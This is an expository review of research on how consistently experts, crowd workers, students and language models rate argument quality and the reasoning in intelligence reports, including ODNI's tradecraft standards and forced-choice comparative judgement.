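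*Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) also compared the experts' scores with the reasons crowd workers gave for finding one argument more convincing than another. The experts' scores for overall quality matched the crowd's preferences better than their scores for any other dimension. But when crowd workers said the weaker argument was off-topic, the experts' scores for local relevance and global relevance each had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the crowd's choice. Only ten pairs of arguments had that label, so the figure is rough, but the researchers concluded that some of the theoretical dimensions are hard to separate in practice.

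### Crowd workers, simpler guidelines and students

In the same paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 crowd workers rate the 304 arguments on all fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings per argument. Alpha between the crowd's average scores and the experts' was 0.54 for appropriateness, 0.43 for overall quality and 0.27 for cogency, but −0.17 for global sufficiency, which means less agreement than expected by chance. They concluded that the crowd handled the task almost as well as the experts.

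That comparison is generous to the crowd, because an average of ten ratings should match an average of three much better than two single ratings match each other. The crowd's results were also unstable. When the researchers split the workers into two groups, each giving five ratings per argument, one group's alpha with the experts on cogency was 0.38 and the other's was 0.05.

Wachsmuth and colleagues called for either a simpler task or stricter guidelines. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) simplified the task over 14 pilot experiments with four trained linguists. It cut the fifteen scores to four, one for overall quality and one for each of the three main dimensions. The sub-dimensions became questions that raters read but did not have to answer, such as whether the justifications "provide enough support to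 draw a conclusion". New crowd workers then rated 200 of the Dagstuhl arguments. They agreed with the original experts more than workers in the earlier crowd study had: 0.46 compared with 0.27 for cogency, and 0.55 compared with 0.43 for overall quality. Because the two studies used different workers, the new guidelines may not explain the whole gain.

The gain didn't carry over to every kind of text. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) used the simplified guidelines to build GAQCorpus, which contains 5,285 arguments from debate forums, question-and-answer forums and restaurant reviews. They treated each review's star rating as the claim and its text as the support. Alpha between the crowd's and the linguists' average scores was 0.42 to 0.53 for question-and-answer posts and 0.31 to 0.33 for reviews, but only 0.11 to 0.21 for debate posts, the type most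 like the Dagstuhl arguments. Ng and colleagues suggest that the new debate posts were more complex than the Dagstuhl texts, many of which were a single sentence.

GAQCorpus also contains signs that raters responded to things other than the quality they were scoring. An argument's length correlated with its cogency score at 0.34 to 0.44, depending on the type of text. Longer arguments may well contain more support, but raters who rewarded length itself would produce the same result. On debate posts, the crowd's scores for the different dimensions correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.96, more strongly than the linguists' scores did.

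Mirzakhmedova and colleagues rewrote the taxonomy's definitions in plainer language and had 108 undergraduates with no background in the field use it to rate arguments. For example, local acceptability became "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." They report an overall alpha of 0.37 for the students, close to the experts' 0.40. However, 163 of the arguments had more than three student ratings, and for each of these the researchers kept only the three that agreed best.

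Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, recalculated alpha on the Dagstuhl arguments with every rater included:

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
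| Experts and students together | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Raters with more expertise clearly agreed more with each other. In the last two rows, alpha for experts and crowd workers together falls between their separate figures, as it should if crowd workers were just noisier than experts. But alpha for experts and students together is lower than for either group alone, which suggests that these two groups differed systematically. Experts' and students' average scores for the overall quality of an argument typically differed by 0.69 on the scale from 1 to 3. This could be because students value different things in an argument, because they worked from rewritten definitions, or because they gave high scores more freely.

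### Noise or a difference of standard

Researchers disagree about what to do with results like these. One response is to treat disagreement between raters as noise and improve the guidelines until it shrinks. Ng and colleagues describe a disagreement that one more sentence in the guidelines could probably resolve. Some of their linguists marked an argument down if its topic was trivial, such as whether Batman is superior to Superman, while others marked such arguments up because it is hard to argue seriously about a silly question.

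*What Pulls the Strings?* (2025) reports the most encouraging figure, an average kappa of 0.77 across the sub-dimensions. Two of its authors reached this agreement after adapting the taxonomy's definitions to online discussions about how easy open-source software is to use. They then discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions slightly. Their agreement was far higher than the Dagstuhl experts', but they had worked out the definitions together. The result shows that two people can come to share a reading of the taxonomy, but not whether a third person could reach the same scores from the written guidelines.

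Romberg and colleagues take the other side, perspectivism. They argue that an argument can have several valid assessments, so researchers should keep individual ratings and study who disagrees with whom. They reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that only 24 included individual ratings. In three, the researchers had excluded raters for being inconsistent with the others. Romberg and colleagues criticise this because it assumes that diversity is an error. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which considers multiple perspectives only when collecting ratings, from strong perspectivism, in which a model's output also represents them.

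A post in GAQCorpus shows why the two sides are hard to separate. The writer claims to defend censorship, but complains of having no freedom to do otherwise and says firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" says. One linguist rated the post's effectiveness 1 out of 5, and another rated it 5. The first hadn't noticed any irony, while the second thought the irony strengthened the writer's position. Lauscher and colleagues treat such cases as a sign that several opinions can be legitimate. But if the post is ironic, the first linguist misread it, and a discussion could have corrected the score.

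Even the Dagstuhl experts, who had helped develop the taxonomy, agreed only moderately, and this is Romberg and colleagues' main evidence that much of the disagreement is legitimate. But inconsistent raters would produce the same figures, and Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate legitimate disagreement from inconsistency. Having the same people rate the same arguments again could separate them, because raters with their own stable standards would mostly repeat their scores, unlike careless ones. The Dagstuhl corpus doesn't allow this check because it has only one score per expert for each argument and dimension. Hartog and Rhodes's historians often contradicted their own earlier verdicts, which shows that inconsistency can account for a large share of disagreement.

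Romberg and colleagues also took the conventional approach to their own disagreements. Three of them sorted the same ten papers into the taxonomy's categories, with an average agreement of 0.52 (kappa). They traced some of the disagreement to unclear instructions about fallacies and refined the guidelines.

Another test is whether an algorithm can learn to predict each rater's judgments. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that algorithms designed for this are more accurate for people who tend to agree with others. This counts somewhat against perspectivism, since dissenters who consistently apply their own standards should be predictable too. Dissenters may be less consistent than other raters, or the algorithms may give too much weight to the majority's judgments.

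*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) allows for both kinds of disagreement, one that better study design can reduce and one that stems from the raters' identities. Their balance probably depends on the dimension. Effectiveness is defined relative to an audience, so guidelines can't remove disagreement between readers who are persuaded by different arguments. Whether a premise bears on its conclusion depends much less on the reader. Local acceptability is a mixed case, because guidelines could specify whose beliefs raters should assume when they judge the death-penalty argument but couldn't settle whether murderers keep their right to life.

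The choice affects how to combine scores. If half the raters give an argument 1 and the other half give it 3 because they have different standards, an average of 2 describes neither group's opinion. In the Dagstuhl corpus, a text that received a 1, a 2 and a 3 has a majority score of 2, the same score as a text that all three experts considered average.

### Language models as raters

Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues hope that language models can overcome many of these difficulties. Their paper, *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), proposes teaching models the theories of argument and what matters in a given setting, so that the standard is explicit. Other researchers have trained models directly on human scores. *AMELIA* (2025), for instance, describes a family of models trained on the Dagstuhl corpus to rate arguments on all fifteen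 dimensions.

The first comparison of language models with the Dagstuhl experts is now mainly of historical interest. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate every argument at least three times. Across repeated runs, alpha was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5. For PaLM 2 it was 0.98 or 0.99, but only 0.76 to 0.78 when the model had to explain its scores. These figures measure agreement between one model's repeated ratings, while the human figures measure agreement between different people. The researchers nevertheless describe the models as more consistent than humans.

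The comparison between models and humans included only arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. The experts agreed unanimously on overall quality for 134 arguments. PaLM 2 reached an alpha of 0.71 on some dimensions, but arguments with unanimous scores are likely to be the easy ones to rate. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local sufficiency (whether the premises support the conclusion) and global sufficiency (whether the writer has dealt with objections).

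Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using a model as an extra rater, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. The increase is mostly an artefact, because three experts and five PaLM 2 runs form 28 pairs, and ten of those pairs compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding a single PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on the taxonomy's three main dimensions. It used a different corpus, in which crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of arguments and chosen the better argument in each pair or declared a tie. The models made the same comparisons, and a statistical method turned the choices into a ranking of 1,271 arguments. The best model, Meta's Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.493 with the crowd workers. Its ranking correlated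 with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

The kappa makes the agreement look much stronger than it is. Ordinarily, a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0. Here, always choosing the first argument gives 0.41 to 0.44, and guessing at random gives 0.29, so the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply. Llama-70B agreed with the crowd workers on 53% of pairs, compared with 47% for always choosing the first argument. If it chose each of the three answers about as often as they did, its ordinary kappa would be about 0.22. Mistral-22B had a reported kappa of about 0.38 even though its ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the human ranking.

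The correlations are better evidence that Llama-70B had some real ability to judge arguments, since always choosing the first argument gives a correlation of only about 0.1. They may also understate that ability, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and Ocampo and colleagues did not measure how reliable those judgements were. All twelve models belong to earlier generations, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems, and they don't show how well a model would agree with experts.

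*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in another field. Three people and three AI judges (language models that rate texts) scored language models' legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the humans. Each AI judge's scores correlated with the humans' average at only 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper warns against using AI judges as a direct substitute for people. But the humans' average was itself unreliable. With an alpha of 0.09 for one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a judge that captured the humans' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with their average at only about 0.48.

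## Intelligence reports scored for logic, alternatives and uncertainty

Very few of the debate posts in the Dagstuhl corpus answered an objection, so they were a poor test of whether experts can judge how a writer deals with rival views. Intelligence reports are a better test, because an analyst who concludes that a factory makes missile parts should also consider what else it might make and say how likely the conclusion is. US intelligence agencies have to evaluate their own reports on points like these.

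The requirement arose from the agencies' failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their wrong judgement in October 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a reform law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and ordered regular reviews of finished reports. ODNI put its criteria into Intelligence Community Directive 203, first published in 2007. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), the 2004 law contained four "tradecraft standards", and the directive increased them to eight and then nine. The table gives the standards' informal names and what they require in the directive's current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

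| Standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty of its main judgements |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses |
| Relevance | Address its readers' concerns and the implications for them |
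| Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| Consistency | Explain how its judgements compare with earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgements |
| Visuals | Use visual information where appropriate |

The standards for logic, alternatives and uncertainty correspond to cogency, consideration of alternatives and calibrated uncertainty. The logic standard is broader than cogency because it requires a main message at the start and unambiguous language, as well as relevant information and coherent reasoning behind every judgement. A badly organised report with sound reasoning could therefore lose marks for logic.

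Under the alternatives standard, analysts should discuss the assumptions behind each rival hypothesis, how likely it is, or what it would mean for US interests. They should also name indicators, or future observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. The standard matters most when the main judgement is very uncertain or when an improbable event would have serious effects.

The uncertainty standard separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Each likelihood term has a fixed range, such as 20–45% for "unlikely", 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain". An analyst might write that a factory probably makes missile parts, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one informant. A rater can check that the analyst has used the right words and given a reason, but can't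 check calibration from a single report.

ODNI's evaluators work from a separate rubric, the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards. According to Marcoci and colleagues, it explains each standard, defines what makes a report poor, fair, good or excellent, and adds notes with examples and tips. Some of the levels depend on quantity. One rater said that fair meant "little" detail and good meant "considerable" detail, with no level in between for a report that offered three or four sentences. The accuracy standard has its own three levels (unclear, conditioned and unconditioned), which describe how the analyst states a judgement, not whether it later proved true.

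### Fifteen raters and sixty-four reports

For the 2019 study *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues recruited fifteen raters through a University of Melbourne mailing list. All had marked essays and had completed or were taking a research degree, but none had used the scale before. The 64 reports answered four invented intelligence problems. The people who wrote the reports were testing an online platform for group reasoning, and included its developers, junior analysts from an intelligence organisation and people recruited through Facebook advertisements.

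The raters began with a two-hour calibration session. After reading the scale, they each scored a sample report, agreed on a score in groups of three, and compared the groups' scores. The session leader helped them agree on how to interpret the criteria. They repeated this with two more reports, then scored a fourth alone so that the leader could check their calibration. Every rater then scored all 64 reports in a random order over four working days, under supervision and without discussing them. The researchers left out the consistency standard, since there were no earlier reports to compare, and added up the scores on the other eight.

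The ICC for a single rater was 0.366 (95% confidence interval 0.268 to 0.495). To see how much averaging would help, the researchers calculated the ICC of the average score for every possible group of two raters, three raters and so on, then took the mean ICC for each group size. The last column shows the ICC that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from 0.366.

| Raters averaged | ICC reported | Predicted |
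|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

For any one group, both kinds of ICC are calculated from the same variances, and the formula converts one into the other, so the close match doesn't independently confirm the formula. A direct test would have compared the average scores of one trio with those of another.

The small groups fall slightly short of the prediction because some raters agreed much better than others. If one pair has a single-rater reliability of 0.1 and another has 0.6, averaging two scores raises these to 0.18 and 0.75, which have a mean of 0.47. Applying the formula to the mean single-rater reliability, 0.35, gives 0.52. Real pairs varied widely, with an interval for two raters of 0.196 to 0.799, so an agency that assigns two people to each report could get very good or very poor consistency depending on who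 they are.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters because 0.608 just counts as good by the convention they use, which is a modest standard. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an ICC of 0.366 means two raters would put a random pair of reports in opposite orders up to 38% of the time. Two separate panels of three would do so up to 29% of the time, and two panels of fifteen up to 15%. The true rates are probably a little lower, because this ICC also counts differences in how harshly raters score, which don't change the order. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take seven raters.

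These figures are for total scores. For separate criteria, the study describes single-rater reliability as poor to fair (below 0.60) and the reliability of the fifteen-rater average as excellent (above 0.75) for everything except visuals. By the formula, a fifteen-rater average can exceed 0.75 only if single-rater reliability is above about 0.17, so the single-rater ICCs for logic, alternatives and uncertainty must lie between roughly 0.17 and 0.59. If one rater's reliability were 0.17, the average of three raters would reach only 0.38.

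Dropping the visuals criterion raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. The criterion's phrase "where appropriate" may have lowered agreement, because it leaves each rater to decide whether a report with no chart failed the standard or didn't need one. The researchers considered dropping the criterion only after seeing the results, so the gain might be smaller with new reports. Still, the result suggests that cutting an unclear criterion can improve reliability much more cheaply than hiring more experts.

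Marcoci and colleagues also tested whether the criteria belong together, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when scores on separate criteria rise and fall together. It averaged 0.61, or 0.71 without accuracy and visuals. Logic correlated most strongly with the rest of the rubric (0.53), followed by distinguishing (0.51) and uncertainty (0.46). The correlations were lower for alternatives (0.38), accuracy (0.19) and visuals (0.09). The researchers treat a low correlation as a reason to consider removing a criterion. However, they calculated alpha separately for each report, from fifteen raters' scores for the same text. A high alpha therefore means that raters who scored a report higher than others did on one criterion, such as logic, tended to score it higher on others, such as uncertainty. General leniency or a halo effect would produce the same pattern, so a higher alpha is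 not necessarily an improvement.

### Ticking boxes

After rating the reports, the participants filled in a questionnaire and joined a three-hour focus group. Their main complaint was that the scale rewarded the presence of a feature more than its quality. One rater said a report could earn marks for "just putting headings and separating information", even if it did so badly. Another said a "box ticker" would rate weak evidence as good because some evidence was there, while a more demanding reader would rate it as poor.

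Raters' scores diverge when some only check whether a report meets each item on the rubric and others judge its quality. They would agree more if they all only checked items, which critics of essay rubrics suspect trained examiners of doing. The raters in this study noticed that they were tempted to do the same.

Several criteria also combined different things. Sourcing covers sources, data and methods, so a report that describes its sources carefully but omits its methods has no obvious score. Some criteria overlapped. One rater said that reports that did excellently on distinguishing information from assumptions "usually automatically" did well on alternatives too. The scale gives no weights for combining the criteria into a total, so raters suspected that their own ideas about the weights had influenced their scores.

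Another complaint was that, on uncertainty, a report that stated a probability without explaining it was rated fair, but one that explained it incorrectly lost marks. Writers who knew this would have a reason to leave out any explanation that might be faulty, even though readers need the explanation to judge the probability. Marcoci and colleagues worry that the scale could therefore encourage overly cautious analysis.

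A report with a fatal flaw could also get a high total score. One rater recalled a report that scored very well for its clear message although it "wasn't addressing the question at all".

Most raters were still fairly or somewhat confident in their assessments. Eight of the fourteen said the scale was fairly useful for separating the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing, four said it was somewhat useful and two said it was only slightly useful. The same research programme later tried having raters choose the better of two reports instead.

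### What training added

An earlier paper from the programme, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018), compared raters with and without training. The raters were postgraduates in London who were new to the scale. In the first experiment, 41 of them had about half an hour to read the scale and then rated 27 reports between them, with three raters per report. In the second, 36 others also spent up to 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on scores for a practice report, and then rated 13 of the original reports.

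| | No calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, average of three raters | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| Typical gap between two raters' totals (out of 24) | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.293 | 0.614 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, the two ICCs correspond to about 0.12 and 0.34 for a single rater, although the paper describes the effect of training on people working alone as negligible. The 0.34 is close to the 0.366 that the Melbourne raters achieved after two hours.

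The improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two ICCs, −0.33 to 0.65 and −0.10 to 0.89, mostly overlap. The researchers also chose the 13 reports because raters had agreed least about them in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have risen a little the second time even without training. This selection can't explain much of the change, though, because the typical gap for those reports had been 5.6 points, hardly more than for the full set.

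The second experiment's design is a more serious problem. Only one group rated each report, and its members had calibrated together. If a group became harsh during its discussion, all its members would score their report low, and the ICC would count this as a real difference between the reports. Some of the rise may therefore come from small groups developing their own standards. *Better Together* avoided this by training everyone in one session and having them all rate every report.

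Training seemed to help less with logic than with uncertainty or alternatives. After a short calibration discussion, raters differed less on uncertainty, alternatives, relevance and visuals, but still disagreed substantially on sourcing, accuracy and logic. Agreement on logic may be harder to reach because spotting a flaw in an argument requires following it closely, whereas people can quickly agree on what counts as mentioning an alternative.

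The only evidence of validity in these studies is the correlation with expert ratings. The experts were members of the research team who had tested the platform, and they rated the reports from 0 to 100 without using ODNI's scale. The average of three experts' ratings had an ICC of 0.794, so the experts agreed with each other more than the trained novices did. But they had spent a long time discussing the problems, which had known solutions. Some of their agreement may have come from recognising reports that reached the right answer, which raters can't do for a conceptual question. Some of the rise in the correlation also follows from the rise in reliability, because inconsistent scores can't correlate strongly with other ratings.

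Marcoci and colleagues also tried requiring a report to reach a minimum level on every criterion to qualify for each overall grade, instead of adding up points. This would stop a report with terrible logic from making up the marks elsewhere. But the ICC fell to about 0 without calibration and to 0.491 with it, and the correlations with the experts fell to 0.262 and 0.512. With minimum levels, a disagreement over one criterion can change the overall grade, while in a sum the errors partly cancel. Rubric designers may have to accept some loss of reliability to make sure that a serious flaw counts.

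### How far this applies inside the agencies

None of these studies used professional evaluators or real intelligence reports. Experienced evaluators might be more consistent, but Marcoci and colleagues doubt they would do much better, because the raters in their study were already used to rubrics and marking. The problems were unusually easy to assess, since each came with all the information needed to solve it. A real report may depend on sources the rater can't see or on years of knowledge about a country, so raters would probably disagree more about it. The reports in the studies do seem to have varied enough in quality. Other users of the platform had rated 40 of the 64, and the average ratings for those reports ranged from 10 to 85 out of 100.

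ODNI's procedure also differs in that two evaluators rate each report independently and then discuss their ratings, and a third person checks the result. Unlike averaging, discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let the more forceful evaluator decide the rating. To measure how reliable this procedure is, ODNI would need two separate teams to rate the same reports.

### Critics of the standards

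Many intelligence scholars doubt that better standards would have prevented the failures that prompted them, arguing that the main errors were political. Marcoci and colleagues recount the case of Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts about his credibility. A senior CIA officer replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curve Ball had said. A strict rating for sourcing might have exposed the report's weakness, but it would probably not have changed the decision to go to war.

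Other critics say the standards are so broad that they are just common sense. The first London experiment is evidence against this, because untrained raters should agree when they apply common-sense standards, and the raters in that experiment mostly didn't.

A deeper objection is that good analysis consists of insight and wisdom, which nobody can reduce to a list. The experts agreed well without a list, which gives this some support. But novices who followed the scale produced scores that correlated with the experts' at about 0.6, so the list seems to capture part of what the experts recognised. Bishop reports that supporters and many critics agree that the standards improve the weakest intelligence analysis, even if they don't improve the best. This fits the complaints about box-ticking, since a checklist is good for catching a report that never mentions an alternative, but much worse for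 telling a shrewd discussion of alternatives from a routine one.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers question whether following the standards makes judgements more accurate, and say the agencies have made a "massive institutional bet" that it does. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the directive's introduction, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed that analysis was improving. If those data were scores on the standards, the improvement could also mean that analysts had learned what evaluators look for. To find out whether the standards improve accuracy, researchers would have to compare the ratings with what later happened, which the studies by Marcoci and colleagues did not attempt.

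### The standards and AI-written analysis

ODNI has made only technical changes to the directive since 2015. One, in 2022, redefined the role of the official who handles complaints about bias and political pressure, and another requires annual training in the standards. The directive still doesn't mention AI, although McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, proposed a paragraph requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. The rating scale seems equally stable, since Bishop was still citing the November 2015 version nine years later.

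*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the existing standards into a scorecard for AI systems, with the same levels from poor to excellent, but the meaning of the standards changed. A system that summarises documents scores well on distinguishing information from assumptions if it links each summary to the reports behind it and comes with documentation of its assumptions. It scores poorly on alternatives if it offers no alternative topics, titles or summaries when the data are sparse or noisy. People can probably apply these checks consistently because they mostly concern what a system displays, but they are weak evidence of how well it reasons.

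The need for better ways to score intelligence reports is growing. According to Ujasusi's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, the CIA plans to have AI "coworkers" draft key judgements and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, while human analysts keep the final sign-off. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit lists as an open research question how to verify that a language model's summaries comply with the directive.

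John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's scale to rate output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to a summary of their article in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgements, and scored best on alternatives, relevance and logic. AI systems have advanced considerably since, so the weaknesses may be out of date. The high scores may also mislead, because language models readily produce a neat section on alternative explanations, and the Melbourne raters had warned that such sections earn credit on the scale even when their content is weak.

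## Choosing the better-reasoned of two texts

Raters using ODNI's scale had to decide how much detail separates a fair report from a good one. Comparative judgement avoids such decisions, because raters only choose the better of two texts. It also removes the effect of raters' harshness, because a rater's harshness doesn't change which text they prefer. Researchers usually trace the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who described it in 1927.

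A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each text. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength s and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose raters compare three arguments, A, B and C, making 15 choices for each pair. They choose A over B 10 times, B over C 10 times and A over C 12 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 10/15, and 4/(4 + 1) equals 12/15. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so software usually reports their natural logarithms, centred on zero. Here the scores are 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

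Even if nobody had compared A with C, the other choices would have produced the same strengths, and the model would have predicted that A beats C 80% of the time. Raters therefore don't have to see every pair, which matters because 100 texts form 4,950 pairs. But the model assumes all the texts lie on one scale. If raters preferred A to B for its logic, B to C for its handling of objections and C to A for its clarity, each by 10 choices to 5, the model would give all three the same strength.

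### A test with known answers

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb et al., 2023) applied the method to problems with known answers. The study belonged to the same research programme as the work on ODNI's scale, where a single rater's scores had been unreliable. Teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve problems such as answering logic questions from law school admission tests, working out where a photograph was taken, and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Each team submitted an answer and a rationale for it. The 279 rationales averaged 162 words.

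Raters read a problem and two teams' rationales side by side, then chose the team that had justified its answer better. The novices were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The experts were five postdoctoral researchers and an advanced PhD student. All six had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and all had taught logic. Neither group had any training in the method.

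| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 218 | 6 |
| Problems covered | 17 | 9 |
| Agreement between two raters | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Chose the rationale with the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

The kappas follow from the percentages. With two options in random positions, chance agreement is 50%, so the experts' kappa is (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62. The accuracy figures exclude pairs whose answers were equally accurate. Raters chose so quickly because they had usually read both rationales in earlier pairs.

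The experts had a slight advantage because they judged only the nine problems closest to their expertise. On those nine, with the same number of ratings per pair, experts chose the more accurate rationale 76% of the time and novices 66%.

This kappa isn't directly comparable with an ICC for rubric scores, but both can be converted to the rate at which two raters would put a pair of texts in the same order. That rate was about 62% for single raters using ODNI's scale. If scores are roughly normally distributed, rubric raters would need a single-rater ICC of about 0.83 to match the experts' 81% agreement, and about 0.60 to match the novices' 71%.

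Forced choice looks much more reliable by this measure, but the texts were also easier to tell apart. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that the rationales ranged from 3 to 856 words. Raters could also agree by recognising a correct answer. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need to have the same people both score and compare the same texts.

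### When raters agree on the wrong text

Because the answers were known, the study can also be used to estimate how often raters who agreed had chosen the less accurate rationale. If experts agreed on 81% of the pairs with unequal answers, as they did on pairs in general, they disagreed on 19%, and in each of those cases one of the two chose the more accurate rationale. Experts chose it 74.4% of the time overall, so both must have chosen it on about 65% of pairs and the less accurate one on about 16%. Two experts who agreed would therefore have chosen the less accurate rationale about one time in five. For two novices, the same calculation gives about one time in three.

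Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since the instructions asked who had justified their answer best, not who was right. A team can use a sensible method and still estimate the number of sweets badly, or estimate it well by luck, so even a perfect judge of reasoning would sometimes choose the rationale with the less accurate estimate.

However, the accuracy figures may overstate how well the experts judged reasoning. Like the experts who rated the intelligence reports, they may sometimes have recognised the right answer instead of judging the reasoning. Many pairs had equally accurate answers, and agreement on those pairs alone would better show how consistently experts judge reasoning, but Marcoci and colleagues report agreement only for all pairs combined.

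The results varied a great deal between problems:

| Problem | Correct answers | Novices chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning 1 | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Critical reasoning 2 | 86% | 36% | – |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Identifying a document | 17% | 74% | – |
| Estimating sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% | – |
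| Simple Bayesian problem | 7% | 52% | 44% |

Some of these percentages rest on very few rationales. On the visual puzzle, for example, only one of the sixteen answers was wrong, so every pair that counted included the same wrong answer.

A problem's difficulty doesn't explain all the differences. Few teams identified the document, but novices recognised the better answers fairly well. In their earlier paper, Marcoci and colleagues point out that someone who works out where a photograph was taken can convince teammates with a link to a street-level image of the place. The answer to the document problem may also have been hard to find but easy to check.

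The Bayesian problem was hard to solve and to check. It described two groups of 100 people, in which 20% of group A and 60% of group B had a flying licence. Someone drawn at random from all 200 said they had no licence, and teams had to estimate the probability that this person belonged to group A. Group A has 80 people without a licence and group B has 40, so the probability is 80/120, or 67%.

Marcoci and colleagues print two of the rationales. One counts the people without licences, as above, and takes a few lines. The other is longer, names Bayes' theorem, defines its symbols and gets 25%. Its arithmetic is right, but it calculates the probability for someone with a licence. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last could easily miss this mistake. The paper doesn't report how raters chose between these two.

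Only about one of the fifteen rationales was correct, so at most 14 of the 105 possible pairs included it. In the other pairs, both answers were wrong, so the experts' 44% doesn't mean that they usually rejected the correct answer. With a standard error of three percentage points, 44% is also only slightly below what guessing would produce. The result does show that training in logic didn't help experts find the less inaccurate of two rationales on this problem, even though they agreed well on pairs in general.

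### Length as a cue

For the nine problems that both groups judged, Marcoci and colleagues calculated how often each rationale won its comparisons. This win rate correlated with accuracy at 0.41 when experts judged and at 0.34 when novices did. Word count alone correlated with accuracy at 0.27.

With a correlation of 0.41, the experts could have chosen the more accurate rationale about three quarters of the time. Most problems had only right and wrong answers, so many rationales were equally accurate, and preferring one of these to another lowers the correlation even though it isn't a mistake. The experts' judgments clearly provided information beyond word count, but a user who couldn't check the answers would have gained less from them than one would expect from the 81% agreement.

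Marcoci and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the experts' preferences from 121 features of the text, such as how often it used words for comparison or elaboration. On new rationales for the same problems, the model's predictions correlated with the experts' preferences at above 0.5. But on new problems, models of this kind struggled to match word count as a predictor of accuracy. The features that experts preferred on some problems apparently predicted correct answers poorly on others.

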